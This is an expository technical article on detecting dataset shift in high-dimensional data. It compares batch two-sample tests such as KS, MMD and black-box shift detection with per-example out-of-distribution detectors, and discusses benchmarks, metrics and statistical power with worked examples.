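# Detecting dataset shift in high-dimensional data: distribution-level tests and per-example out-of-distribution detection

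## Two questions: has the batch changed, and is this example foreign?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model is later applied to. A model's measured accuracy holds only for data like the test data, so if a shift goes unnoticed, users may rely on a figure that no longer applies. Shift must usually be detected without labels, the correct answers for the new data, because labels arrive late, cost money or never arrive.

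The typical setting is a deployed classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine one trained in August to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays. In its training data 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for several months the model predicts pneumonia in about that share of patients. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5%. Since the model is the same, the X-rays must have changed. An epidemic would cause such a jump, and a new X-ray machine might too, if the model misclassifies its images.

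The clinic's staff can ask two questions about the unlabelled X-rays. The first is whether the week's images, taken together, still come from the population that supplied the training data. The second is whether the single image now on the screen is the sort the model learned from, rather than something foreign such as a ruined exposure or a picture of a knee. The two questions require different families of methods, and the answer can be yes to one and no to the other.

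### What can change, and what unlabelled inputs can show

Write x for an input and y for its label. The source distribution, p, is the distribution the model learned from, and the target distribution, q, is the one its new inputs come from. Both cover inputs and labels jointly, and a joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). For example, a clinic might begin to see older patients, while any given X-ray implies the same chance of pneumonia as before. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). This fits an epidemic in which more patients have pneumonia but the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before. Lipton and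 colleagues, following earlier work on causality, associate covariate shift with tasks where the input causes the label, and label shift with tasks where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). If hospitals adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, the same film can get a different label. Label shift also changes p(y|x). During an epidemic, for example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia than it was in summer. But an epidemic also increases the proportion of diseased lungs among the inputs, whereas a new definition may leave the inputs unchanged.

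In that pure case, where q(x) = p(x), no method can detect the change without labels. Everything a monitor can compute without them, including the model's predictions and confidence, is a function of x, so its distribution stays the same if the distribution of x does. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a simulation of pure concept shift in two application domains, in which every label-free metric changed by exactly zero in every window of data. Label-free monitoring therefore relies on the assumption, stated in *Time to Retrain?* (2024), that when the relation between labels and inputs changes, the inputs often change too. Where that is doubtful, monitoring requires labels for at least some of the new data.

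Even when the inputs change, they do not determine what has happened to the labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two classes, each a bell curve around its own mean, mixed in different proportions in the source and target. If the source mixture is 50/50 and the target mixture is 70/30, an input exactly halfway between the means still has a 50% chance of belonging to the first class under covariate shift, but a 70% chance under label shift. The target inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. The paper proves more generally that even complete knowledge of the source and of the target inputs determines a classifier's target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also uniquely specifies q(y|x).

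An analyst can still observe only a change in p(x), whatever its cause. To call it "covariate shift" or "label shift", they need other information, such as knowing that it is January.

### Two null hypotheses

Both questions can be framed as statistical tests. A test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that nothing unusual has happened, and measures how badly the data fit it.

A batch test gives one verdict on a batch, a set of unlabelled target examples judged together. It compares the batch with a reference sample, source data held out from training. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, write its null hypothesis as an equality of distributions. A per-example detector computes a score for each input on its own and labels the input in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD) according to a threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers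 with Conformal p-values*, state the null hypothesis for this case, one for every input xᵢ. Side by side:

| | Batch test | Per-example detector |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | p(x) = q(x) | xᵢ comes from p |
| Evidence | the whole batch against the reference sample | one score against the scores of the reference sample |
| Number of verdicts | one per batch | one per input |

Rabanser and colleagues note that with a batch of one, shift detection reduces to anomaly detection, the search for single odd points. In high dimensions, most methods for either task first compute a representation, a lower-dimensional output such as the model's class probabilities, and test or score that instead of the raw input. An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels, for example, is a list of 262,144 numbers, and a few hundred examples are too few to compare two distributions over such lists directly.

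The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Bates and colleagues compute it for a single input by ranking. Suppose that low scores mean strange inputs and that the reference sample holds n examples. Then

p-value = (1 + number of reference scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1)

If nine of 999 reference examples score as low as the new input or lower, the p-value is 10/1000, or 0.01. The significance level, α, is a cut-off the user fixes in advance, commonly 0.05. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most α.

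The false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is the probability of reporting a shift, or an OOD example, when there is none. A valid test keeps it at or below α. The ranking rule's guarantee holds on average over possible reference samples, and Bates and colleagues show that someone with one unlucky sample can face a higher rate for as long as they use it. The guarantee also requires a reference sample free of outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) starts from the problem that real reference data often contain a few by mistake.

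At a 5% false-positive rate, a batch test run once a week on unchanged data will raise two or three false alarms a year, while a per-example detector run on 10,000 ordinary inputs a week will flag about 500 of them.

Power is the probability that a test detects a shift when there is one, at a fixed false-alarm rate. It grows with the size of the shift and, for batch tests, with the size of the batch. Batch tests are usually compared by their power. A p-value above α is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because a test with low power will usually produce one even when there is a shift.

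### When the answers differ

A classifier for cats and dogs has source data with equal numbers of each, but its target data are 70% cats. The animals in each class look like those in the source data, so the only change is label shift.

A per-example detector that has a 5% false-alarm rate and flags cats as often as dogs will flag about five of 100 source images and about five of 100 target images. If it instead flagged 8% of dogs and 2% of cats, its overall rate would fall from 5% to 3.8% during the shift. Even the best possible detector, designed with the new proportions known in advance, would flag only 7% of target images at the same 5% false-alarm rate, and it would do so by flagging only cats. Strictly speaking, the null hypothesis is false for all 100 target images, since they all come from q. The detector's power against this shift is still only 5% to 7%, because each image on its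 own could just as well have come from p.

If the classifier labels every image correctly, a batch test can use the number of cats in a batch of 100 as its test statistic. Under the null hypothesis, the expected count is 50, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The shifted batch contains 70 cats on average, which is four standard errors higher. The p-value for a count of 70 is the probability of a count at least that far from 50, in either direction, if nothing has changed, and it is about 8 in 100,000. A test that raises the alarm at 39 cats or fewer, or at 61 or more, has a false-alarm rate of 3.5% and a power of about 98%.

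A classifier's mistakes make a change in class proportions harder to detect. If the model is right on 90% of cats and 90% of dogs, the expected number of predicted cats is 66, still 3.2 standard errors above 50. At 60% accuracy it is 54, less than one standard error above, and a model that guesses at random predicts 50 cats on average whatever the batch contains. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, the distribution of predicted classes changes if and only if the true class proportions change, provided that every target class occurs in the source data and the confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix records how often the model predicts each class for each true class, and random guessing makes it non-invertible.

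The same pattern occurs in hospitals, with patient groups in place of cats and dogs. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a classifier for diabetic eye disease on a collection of 130,486 retinal images. Its sensitivity, the share of cases needing referral that it caught, ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. The classifier would therefore perform worse than its validation figures suggest at a hospital that mostly serves a group with low sensitivity, even though each image there resembles images in the source data. Because of this resemblance, Koch and colleagues judge conventional outlier detection unsuitable for such shifts. They simulated several by changing the mix of patients. One batch test, which trains a second classifier to tell source images from target images, detected every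 simulated shift towards patients with additional illnesses, using 500 images from each side for training and 500 more for the test. These were complete changes of population, and a gradual drift would be harder to detect.

The opposite case is a very large batch of ordinary images that includes a handful of solid green frames caused by a camera fault. A per-example detector can pick out each green frame because its score is unlike that of any image in the reference sample. The batch test will probably not detect a change, because it compares overall distributions, and a few frames move the class counts and averages by less than ordinary sampling variation does. Whether it does depends on the batch size and on the affected share, the fraction of the batch that comes from the new distribution. Even if it did, most batch tests could not identify the frames responsible. Rabanser and colleagues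 say that their own framework cannot decide whether any given sample is in- or out-of-distribution.

However, a detector may not flag an example that looks strange to a person. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the common scores measure either how unsure the classifier is between its known classes or how far the input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input comes from p. A classifier for cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with full confidence if the aeroplane shares the features that separate the two animals.

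### What each verdict supports

Disagreement detectors, a third family, detect shift by measuring how much models that agree on source data differ, or can be made to differ, on a new batch. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained models to contradict the deployed classifier on the new inputs while still matching it on the old ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, sampled the competing predictions from a probabilistic version of the network's last layer.

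Like a batch test, a disagreement detector assesses the model's situation as a whole, so it supports decisions about the whole model, such as withdrawing it, retraining it, or collecting labels to measure its performance. Retraining should seldom be the immediate response. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that a hospital first look for the root cause of an alarm and then decide whether to correct anything. The problem may be in the data collection and not the model. A shift can also be benign, meaning that it does not lower accuracy by more than a stated margin. The classifier that is right on 90% of cats and 90% of dogs is right on 90% of any mixture of the two, so an alarm at a 70/30 mixture would be correct even though overall accuracy had not dropped.

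A per-example verdict concerns one prediction, so the system can withhold that answer and refer the input to a person while the model keeps handling the rest. The drawback is false alarms. If one input in 1,000 is foreign and the detector catches them all at a false-alarm rate of 5%, then among 100,000 inputs it flags 100 foreign ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so reviewers spend 98% of their effort on ordinary inputs. Bates and colleagues, whose applications include fraud checks, therefore also control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged.

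## How detectors are tested: datasets, simulated shifts and metrics

To measure how often a detector is right, experimenters need data in which they know whether there is a shift. They can alter an existing dataset, collect similar data again or in another place, or pair a dataset with an unrelated one. Researchers who study batch tests and disagreement detectors mostly use altered or newly collected data, while those who study per-example detectors mostly use pairs of unrelated datasets, so scores from the two literatures often measure performance on different problems.

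### Altering existing data

With an artificial shift, the experimenter controls its type, its strength and the affected share. Rabanser and colleagues worked mainly with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They left the source data alone and changed only the test images:

- Noise: they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 to the pixels.
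- Image changes: they rotated, moved and zoomed the pictures, by 10 degrees, 5% and 10% at the mildest and by 90 degrees, 40% and 40% at the strongest.
- Knock-out: they removed some or all images of one class, which produces label shift.
- Adversarial changes: they altered pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

The experiments used shares of 10%, 50% and 100%, and gave the tests between 10 and 10,000 target images. The meaning of these percentages depends on the shift. At 10%, noise alters a tenth of all the images, but knock-out removes only a tenth of one class. In a balanced set of ten classes, that class falls from 10% of the images to about 9%, which is far harder to detect.

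Experimenters can also split one dataset by a known attribute, such as viewing angle. For COIL-100, which shows 100 objects from all sides, Rabanser and colleagues put views from 0 to 175 degrees in the source and the rest in the target.

Artificial shifts may not resemble those that occur in deployment. The no-shift case also needs checking, because the same tests flagged a difference between MNIST's official training and test images, which Rabanser and colleagues had assumed came from the same distribution.

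### Collecting data anew or elsewhere

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated reported accuracies. They built a second test set, CIFAR-10.1, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. CIFAR-10 is a cleaned subset of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures found by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its noun, took the 25 most common nouns in each class, and looked for unused pictures under the same 250 nouns. One author selected about 9,000 candidates after viewing the existing images for each noun, and another removed the unclear ones. The team then sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images, keeping the original proportions of nouns, and discarded near-duplicates. They ran no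 classifier on the images until the set was complete.

Common networks with 93% accuracy on the old test set reached only about 85% on the new one, and the best model fell from 97% to 93%. The ranking of the models barely changed, and newer models lost less, so Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to small natural differences between the images rather than to overfitting. The two sets look almost alike to a person, which makes this shift a hard test for a detector.

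The shift in Camelyon17 has a more obvious cause, a change of hospital. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real shifts, includes a version of this dataset, which contains lymph-node slides from five hospitals. Each input is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, labelled by whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain tumour. Three hospitals supply 302,436 training patches and 33,560 held-out patches. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), both groups come from the same 30 slides, while the 85,054 test patches come from ten slides at another hospital. The remaining hospital supplies 34,904 validation patches. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network with 97% accuracy on the training hospitals reached 79% and 67% on the other two.

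Ginsberg and colleagues note that the test hospital's images have visibly higher contrast, which they attribute to different equipment. Staining also varies from slide to slide. Since the held-out source patches come from the same slides as the training patches, a detector may be responding partly to new slides rather than to a new hospital. There is also only one test hospital, so a high score does not show that the detector would detect a shift to other hospitals.

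UCI Heart Disease contains records of 920 patients from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The task is to predict whether a patient has heart disease. Ginsberg and colleagues used nine of the 76 attributes, including age, cholesterol and maximum heart rate, and filled in missing values with a statistical model. The 597 patients from Cleveland and Hungary form the source, leaving 323 for the target.

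They trained classifiers on each source and measured how much the shift reduced performance. For the patient data they used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Source | Target | Performance, source to target |
|---|---|---|---|
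| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | about 2,000 new images | accuracy 0.87 to 0.77 |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals 1–3 | hospital 5 | accuracy 0.93 to 0.81 |
| UCI Heart Disease | Cleveland, Hungary | Switzerland, Long Beach | AUROC 0.88 to 0.70 (decision trees), 0.85 to 0.42 (neural network) |

Ginsberg and colleagues treat all three as covariate shift. Both image datasets have balanced classes, so class proportions do not change, but the way the data were collected does not guarantee that p(y|x) stayed the same. The network's 0.42 is worse than guessing, which may mean that some attributes relate to disease differently at the target clinics.

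### Pairing a dataset with an unrelated one

Testing a per-example detector requires inputs labeled as in-distribution or OOD. Usually, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and label every image from a second dataset OOD, provided the two share no classes. Such pairs can differ in two ways. A semantic shift introduces new classes, as when an animal classifier receives an image of a car. A covariate shift changes how the images look but not their classes, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred.

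*OpenOOD* (2022), a common test platform for detectors, uses this distinction to separate near-OOD datasets, which show only a semantic change, from far-OOD datasets, which also show an obvious covariate change. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended the platform to about 40 methods and to ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of its benchmarks are:

| Source | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
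|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD by content. They found no clear line for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so there they sorted by how well existing detectors performed. Far-OOD images are therefore easier to detect on ImageNet partly by definition. The terms also vary between benchmarks. *MultiOOD* (2024) uses near-OOD when the in-distribution and OOD classes come from the same dataset, and far-OOD when they come from different ones. Under that definition, Tiny ImageNet would be far-OOD for CIFAR-10, although OpenOOD classes it as near-OOD.

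Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, and excluded two older datasets whose visible processing artefacts made detection trivial. Earlier researchers had often tuned detectors on the test images, which makes results look too good, so version 1.5 provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not occur in the test. Later work, such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), still reports results on these CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks.

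In another setting, full-spectrum detection, Zhang and colleagues add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the test and count them as in-distribution. A detector that flags a noisy photograph of a dog is therefore wrong, whereas in the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, a batch test that detects a shift in a batch of noisy photographs is right. CIFAR-10.1 can also be counted either way, because the batch has shifted but every image belongs to a known class.

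Even for new classes, the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution can be arbitrary. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the sorites paradox, in which no single grain of sand turns a non-heap into a heap. Class names can separate "African bush elephant" from "African elephant", and a picture labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is a known class. The paper therefore introduces IS-OOD, a benchmark that grades images by how far they shift from ImageNet-1K.

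The grading uses CLIP, a model that gives an image and a matching caption similar lists of numbers, called features. Long and colleagues wrote captions that differed only in the object or only in the style, and used them to learn a transformation that moves information about the object into one half of the features and information about style into the other. They applied it to images and measured each image's distance to the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image, separately for each half. They then divided 11.6 million images from the larger ImageNet-21K into 64 groups, one for each combination of eight levels of semantic change and eight of covariate change. The groups are very uneven in size. Only 898 images have the highest semantic level and the lowest covariate level, and none have the lowest semantic level and the highest covariate level, so they also generated images in 51 styles, with 5,000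 in each group.

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors, and the AUROC of most rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest to the highest semantic level. A benchmark full of images whose content is very different from the training data will therefore make most detectors look better than they are. The grades depend on CLIP, though, and Long and colleagues concede that its text and image features do not match perfectly. The semantic and style scales are also not fully separate, since the style half alone still identified the right class for 7.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

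Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, labelled each class of ImageNet and Places365 as in-distribution or out-of-distribution by its similarity to the training classes. A detector's performance depended on how they divided the classes.

More recent critics have found errors in the labels themselves. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark of scanned documents on which one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, although a classifier trained with the labels separated the two groups perfectly. Memos, the class labeled as OOD, had been in the training data, so the detector rated them as more familiar than the held-out documents. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes a similar overlap in object detection, the task of locating objects within an image, where some OOD images contain objects of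 known classes. It adds near, far and farther splits, and also measures how often a model overlooks an unknown object, which AUROC does not capture.

### What the metrics measure

Rabanser and colleagues report detection accuracy, the share of runs in which a test at α = 0.05 detects a shift. They average it over runs that all contain a shift, so it estimates the test's power. They used five random splits per setting. With two datasets and three proportions of affected examples, each type of shift has 30 runs, which gives a standard error of up to nine percentage points.

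Ginsberg and colleagues also report power, as TPR@5, the true-positive rate at a 5% significance level. They set the false-alarm rate empirically by running each test on 100 source batches and choosing the threshold that 5% of the results exceeded. They then counted how many of 100 target batches exceeded it. The standard error of TPR@5 is at most five percentage points. Because the threshold also rests on 100 runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%. Rabanser and colleagues instead used computed p-values and corrected for multiple tests with a rule they call conservative. Such a rule can push the false-alarm rate below 5% and reduce power, so the same test could score differently in the two papers.

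For per-example detectors, AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution one. It covers all thresholds, whereas a deployed detector uses only one. FPR@95, the false-positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. The two metrics can diverge. For example, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, reports three detectors with useful AUROC on some kinds of anomaly but poor FPR@95 overall.

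FPR@95 also depends on which group counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. If in-distribution inputs are positive instead, FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Suppose that in-distribution scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The same detector, with an AUROC of 0.81, then has an FPR@95 of 90% under the first convention and 43% under the second.

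The share of alarms that are right depends on how common OOD inputs are, so none of these figures measures it. Suppose a detector has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD. It catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are right. This detector is excellent by benchmark standards. If its scores for ordinary and OOD inputs followed normal distributions with equal variance, its AUROC would be 0.99. The ImageNet-1K benchmark has 45,000 ordinary images and 49,000 OOD images from SSB-hard, and in that mixture 95% of the detector's alarms would be right. When 1% of inputs are OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%, at the same recall, for half the alarms to be right.

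### What moves a batch test's score

Batch tests count batches, and AUROC on OpenOOD counts images, so the numbers are not on one scale. Suppose that a score has a standard deviation of 1, and that its mean is 0.5 higher for shifted images. The AUROC for single images is only 0.64, and at a 5% false-alarm rate the score detects 13% of them. Now let a batch test compare the average score of n target images, of which a share s has shifted, with the average of m reference images. The expected difference, in standard errors, is

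z = 0.5 s / √(1/n + 1/m)

The test reports a shift when the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors, and its power follows from the normal distribution:

| Batch size n | Affected share s | Reference sample m | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 50 | 100% | 1,000 | 96% |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 80% |
| 50 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 97% |

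The share of affected images has the largest effect on power. If it falls to a tenth, both samples need a hundred times as many images to keep the same power. A small reference sample also limits power, however large the batch. With 1,000 reference images and an affected share of 10%, power would never exceed 47%.

Published experiments differ in all of these choices. Rabanser and colleagues averaged their results over shares of shifted examples from 10% to 100%. With 100 images, their best method's detection accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.64 over that range. Ginsberg and colleagues drew every example in their batches of 10, 20 or 50 from the target. For the methods that do not train on the batch, they used reference samples of 1,000 images, or 120 patients for UCI Heart Disease.

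The number of repeated draws does not affect a test's expected score, only how far the reported figure may stray from it. But many draws from a small dataset can make a result look more precise than it is. A hundred batches of 50 from 323 patients use each patient about 15 times, so the standard error reflects random variation from sampling these patients but not how much other clinics might differ.

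## Batch tests on a reduced representation

A batch test on high-dimensional data usually takes four steps:

1. Choose a function that turns each input into a short list of numbers, and fit it on the training data.
2. Apply the function to every example in the reference sample and in the batch.
3. Run a two-sample test, which calculates a p-value for the null hypothesis that both sets of outputs come from the same distribution.
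4. If there is a p-value for each output, combine them into a single verdict.

The reference sample has to be separate from the training data because a network is often more confident on images it was trained on than on new ones. A test that used training images as its reference could detect a shift because of that difference alone.

Rabanser and colleagues compared eight representations with this procedure. The simplest was the raw pixels, with no reduction. Principal component analysis kept the 32 directions in which the training images vary most, and a sparse random projection formed 32 random weighted sums of pixels. Two autoencoders, which are networks with a narrow middle layer, produced 32 numbers each. One was trained to reconstruct its input from those numbers, and the other kept its random initial weights. An image classifier provided two more representations, its softmax outputs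 (one probability per class) and its predicted class alone. The last was the output of a domain classifier, a model trained to separate source from target examples.

### Testing one output at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of a single output. Let R(z) be the share of reference examples whose output is at most z, and B(z) the same share for the batch. The KS statistic is the largest gap between them:

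Z = max over z of |R(z) − B(z)|

Suppose 40% of reference images and 65% of batch images have a cat probability of at most 0.1. If no other cut-off gives a larger gap, Z is 0.25. With 100 images in each set, a single test at the 5% level reports a shift when Z exceeds about 0.19.

A representation with 32 outputs requires 32 such tests. If they were independent and each had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 81%. The Bonferroni rule prevents this by reporting a shift only if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K. For 32 outputs and an α of 5%, the threshold is 0.05/32, or 0.0016. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however the outputs are related. The rule is conservative when they are strongly related. If all 32 outputs were copies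 of one another, the false-alarm rate would be 0.16%.

The correction reduces power less than the tiny threshold suggests. With 100 examples on each side, the gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.19 for one output to 0.24 for ten, 0.27 for 32 and 0.34 for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. A bigger limitation is that separate tests cannot detect a change in how outputs relate to each other. If two outputs rise and fall together in the source but vary independently in the target, each can still have the same distribution in both.

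When the representation is just the predicted class, there are no ordered values to compare, and Rabanser and colleagues used the chi-squared test. It counts how often each class occurs in the reference sample and in the batch, and calculates the count E expected in each cell if both had the same proportions. With O for the observed count, the statistic is

X² = sum over all cells of (O − E)² / E

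For example, if the classifier predicts 50 cats and 50 dogs in the reference sample and 70 cats and 30 dogs in the batch, the expected counts are 60 cats and 40 dogs in each. X² is then 8.3, which gives a p-value of 0.004 for two classes. The p-value for 70 cats was far smaller in the earlier example because the source proportion was known there, whereas here it is estimated from 100 images.

### Testing all outputs together

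The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all outputs at once. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / γ²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two lists of outputs. Identical examples have a similarity of 1, and distant ones a similarity close to 0. The bandwidth γ sets what counts as distant, and the median heuristic sets it to the median distance between all pairs in the pooled data. The estimator is

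MMD² = (mean similarity of two reference examples) + (mean similarity of two batch examples) − 2 × (mean similarity of a reference example and a batch example)

where the first two means leave out the comparison of an example with itself. If both samples come from the same distribution, the expected value is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD² is zero only in that case, so the test will detect any difference between the output distributions if it has enough data, including a change in how outputs relate.

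The p-value comes from a permutation test. The analyst pools the two samples, shuffles them, treats the first m examples as the reference sample and the rest as the batch, and recomputes MMD². After many shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share of shuffled values at least as large as the original. This works because, under the null hypothesis, it makes no difference which sample an example came from.

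MMD takes a lot of computation because it computes the similarity of every pair of examples. Two samples of 1,000 make about two million pairs, and samples ten times as large make about a hundred times as many. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran it only on batches of up to 1,000 examples.

### Why power falls as the dimension grows

MMD can also be applied to raw pixels, but it has little power against many shifts there. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traces the belief that MMD keeps its power in high dimensions partly to a confusion between estimation and testing. The error in estimating MMD² does not grow with the number of dimensions, but the true MMD² may shrink as dimensions are added, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero.

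The result of such a comparison depends on how the shift changes as dimensions are added. Some earlier simulations had moved the mean in every dimension, so the total difference grew with the dimension and power hardly fell. Reddi and colleagues proposed keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, which measures how easily two distributions can in principle be told apart from samples. In their main example, both distributions are Gaussian with variance 1 in every dimension, and the means differ by 1 in the first dimension and are equal in all others, so the added dimensions contain only noise.

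With the median heuristic, the true MMD² in this example falls roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. It is about 90 times smaller at 3,072 dimensions than at 32. The estimate's random variation falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√d. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, power fell as the dimension grew at every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic was the best choice for Gaussian data but not for Laplace data, which has heavier tails. Tests based on distances between points lost power in the same way.

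Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues proved in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) that when two distributions differ only in their means, Gaussian MMD has asymptotically the same power as tests designed for differences in means. If the variance is also equal in all directions, no test does better without some knowledge of where the shift is. The loss of power is therefore due to the problem itself rather than to kernels.

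This equivalence makes the loss easy to quantify. In the Gaussian example, with 100 examples on each side and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on the squared distance between the sample means has a power of about 99% at 32 dimensions, 35% at 784 (the pixels of an MNIST image) and 16% at 3,072. KS tests with the Bonferroni rule would detect the same shift at 3,072 dimensions at least 70% of the time, because all of it lies in one coordinate. If the shift were spread evenly over all coordinates, each coordinate's mean would move by only 0.018, and KS tests would detect almost nothing, while the power of MMD would still be 16%.

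A representation helps if it keeps the shift and discards the noise. Reducing 3,072 dimensions to 32 raises the power of MMD from 16% to 99% if the 32 include the shifted coordinate. If they don't, power falls to 5%, the false-alarm rate. So choosing a representation amounts to guessing which shifts will occur.

### Black-box shift detection

For label shift, a classifier's predictions are a good representation to test, and the reason can be derived in a few lines. Lipton and colleagues call this method black-box shift detection (BBSD) because it uses only the classifier's outputs, which may be inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

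Write ŷ for the predicted class. Label shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged, so the classifier's chance of predicting class i for an input of class j stays the same:

q(ŷ = i | y = j) = p(ŷ = i | y = j)

Adding up over the true classes gives the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class i:

q(ŷ = i) = sum over j of p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

The probabilities p(ŷ = i | y = j) form the confusion matrix C, which the analyst can estimate from labelled source data. The equation therefore says that the predicted-class proportions are C times the true class proportions. The same holds in the source, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

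change in predicted proportions = C × change in true proportions

If C is invertible, the left side is zero only when the true class proportions have not changed. Any change in them therefore changes the predictions, and a large enough batch will reveal it.

C is not invertible if two different mixtures of classes give the same predicted proportions. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and wolves recognises every cat but labels half of the dogs and half of the wolves "dog", and the rest "wolf". Replacing dogs with wolves in the batch then doesn't change the predicted proportions. The softmax outputs may still differ between dogs and wolves, and for such cases Lipton and colleagues suggest using them instead of the predicted class. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes the corresponding "soft" confusion matrix, which is computed as if each prediction were drawn at random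 from the softmax probabilities.

Solving the equation also gives the new class proportions. Suppose the pneumonia classifier detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of healthy patients. When the true rate is 0.1%, it predicts pneumonia in 0.1% of patients. If it now predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients, the true rate q satisfies 0.05 = 0.8q + 0.0002(1 − q), which gives 6.2%. Later methods such as *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) build on this equation.

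These estimates require more accurate inputs than detection does, because a detection test compares predictions directly and does not need to invert the matrix. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that the inversion can amplify small errors in the matrix. If a cat-and-dog classifier is right 90% of the time, an error of one percentage point in the predicted share of cats becomes 1.25 points in the estimated true share, and at 60% accuracy it becomes five points.

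On MNIST, Lipton and colleagues found that BBSD kept its false-alarm rate at the intended level and gained power as the classifier improved. It outperformed kernel tests on the images and did nearly as well as a test on the true labels, which would not be available in practice.

### Shifts that a representation misses

Analysts seldom know whether a shift is pure label shift, but they can test the classifier's outputs anyway. The distribution of a fixed function's outputs can change only if the distribution of its inputs does, so a valid test on the outputs keeps its false-alarm rate without assuming a particular type of shift.

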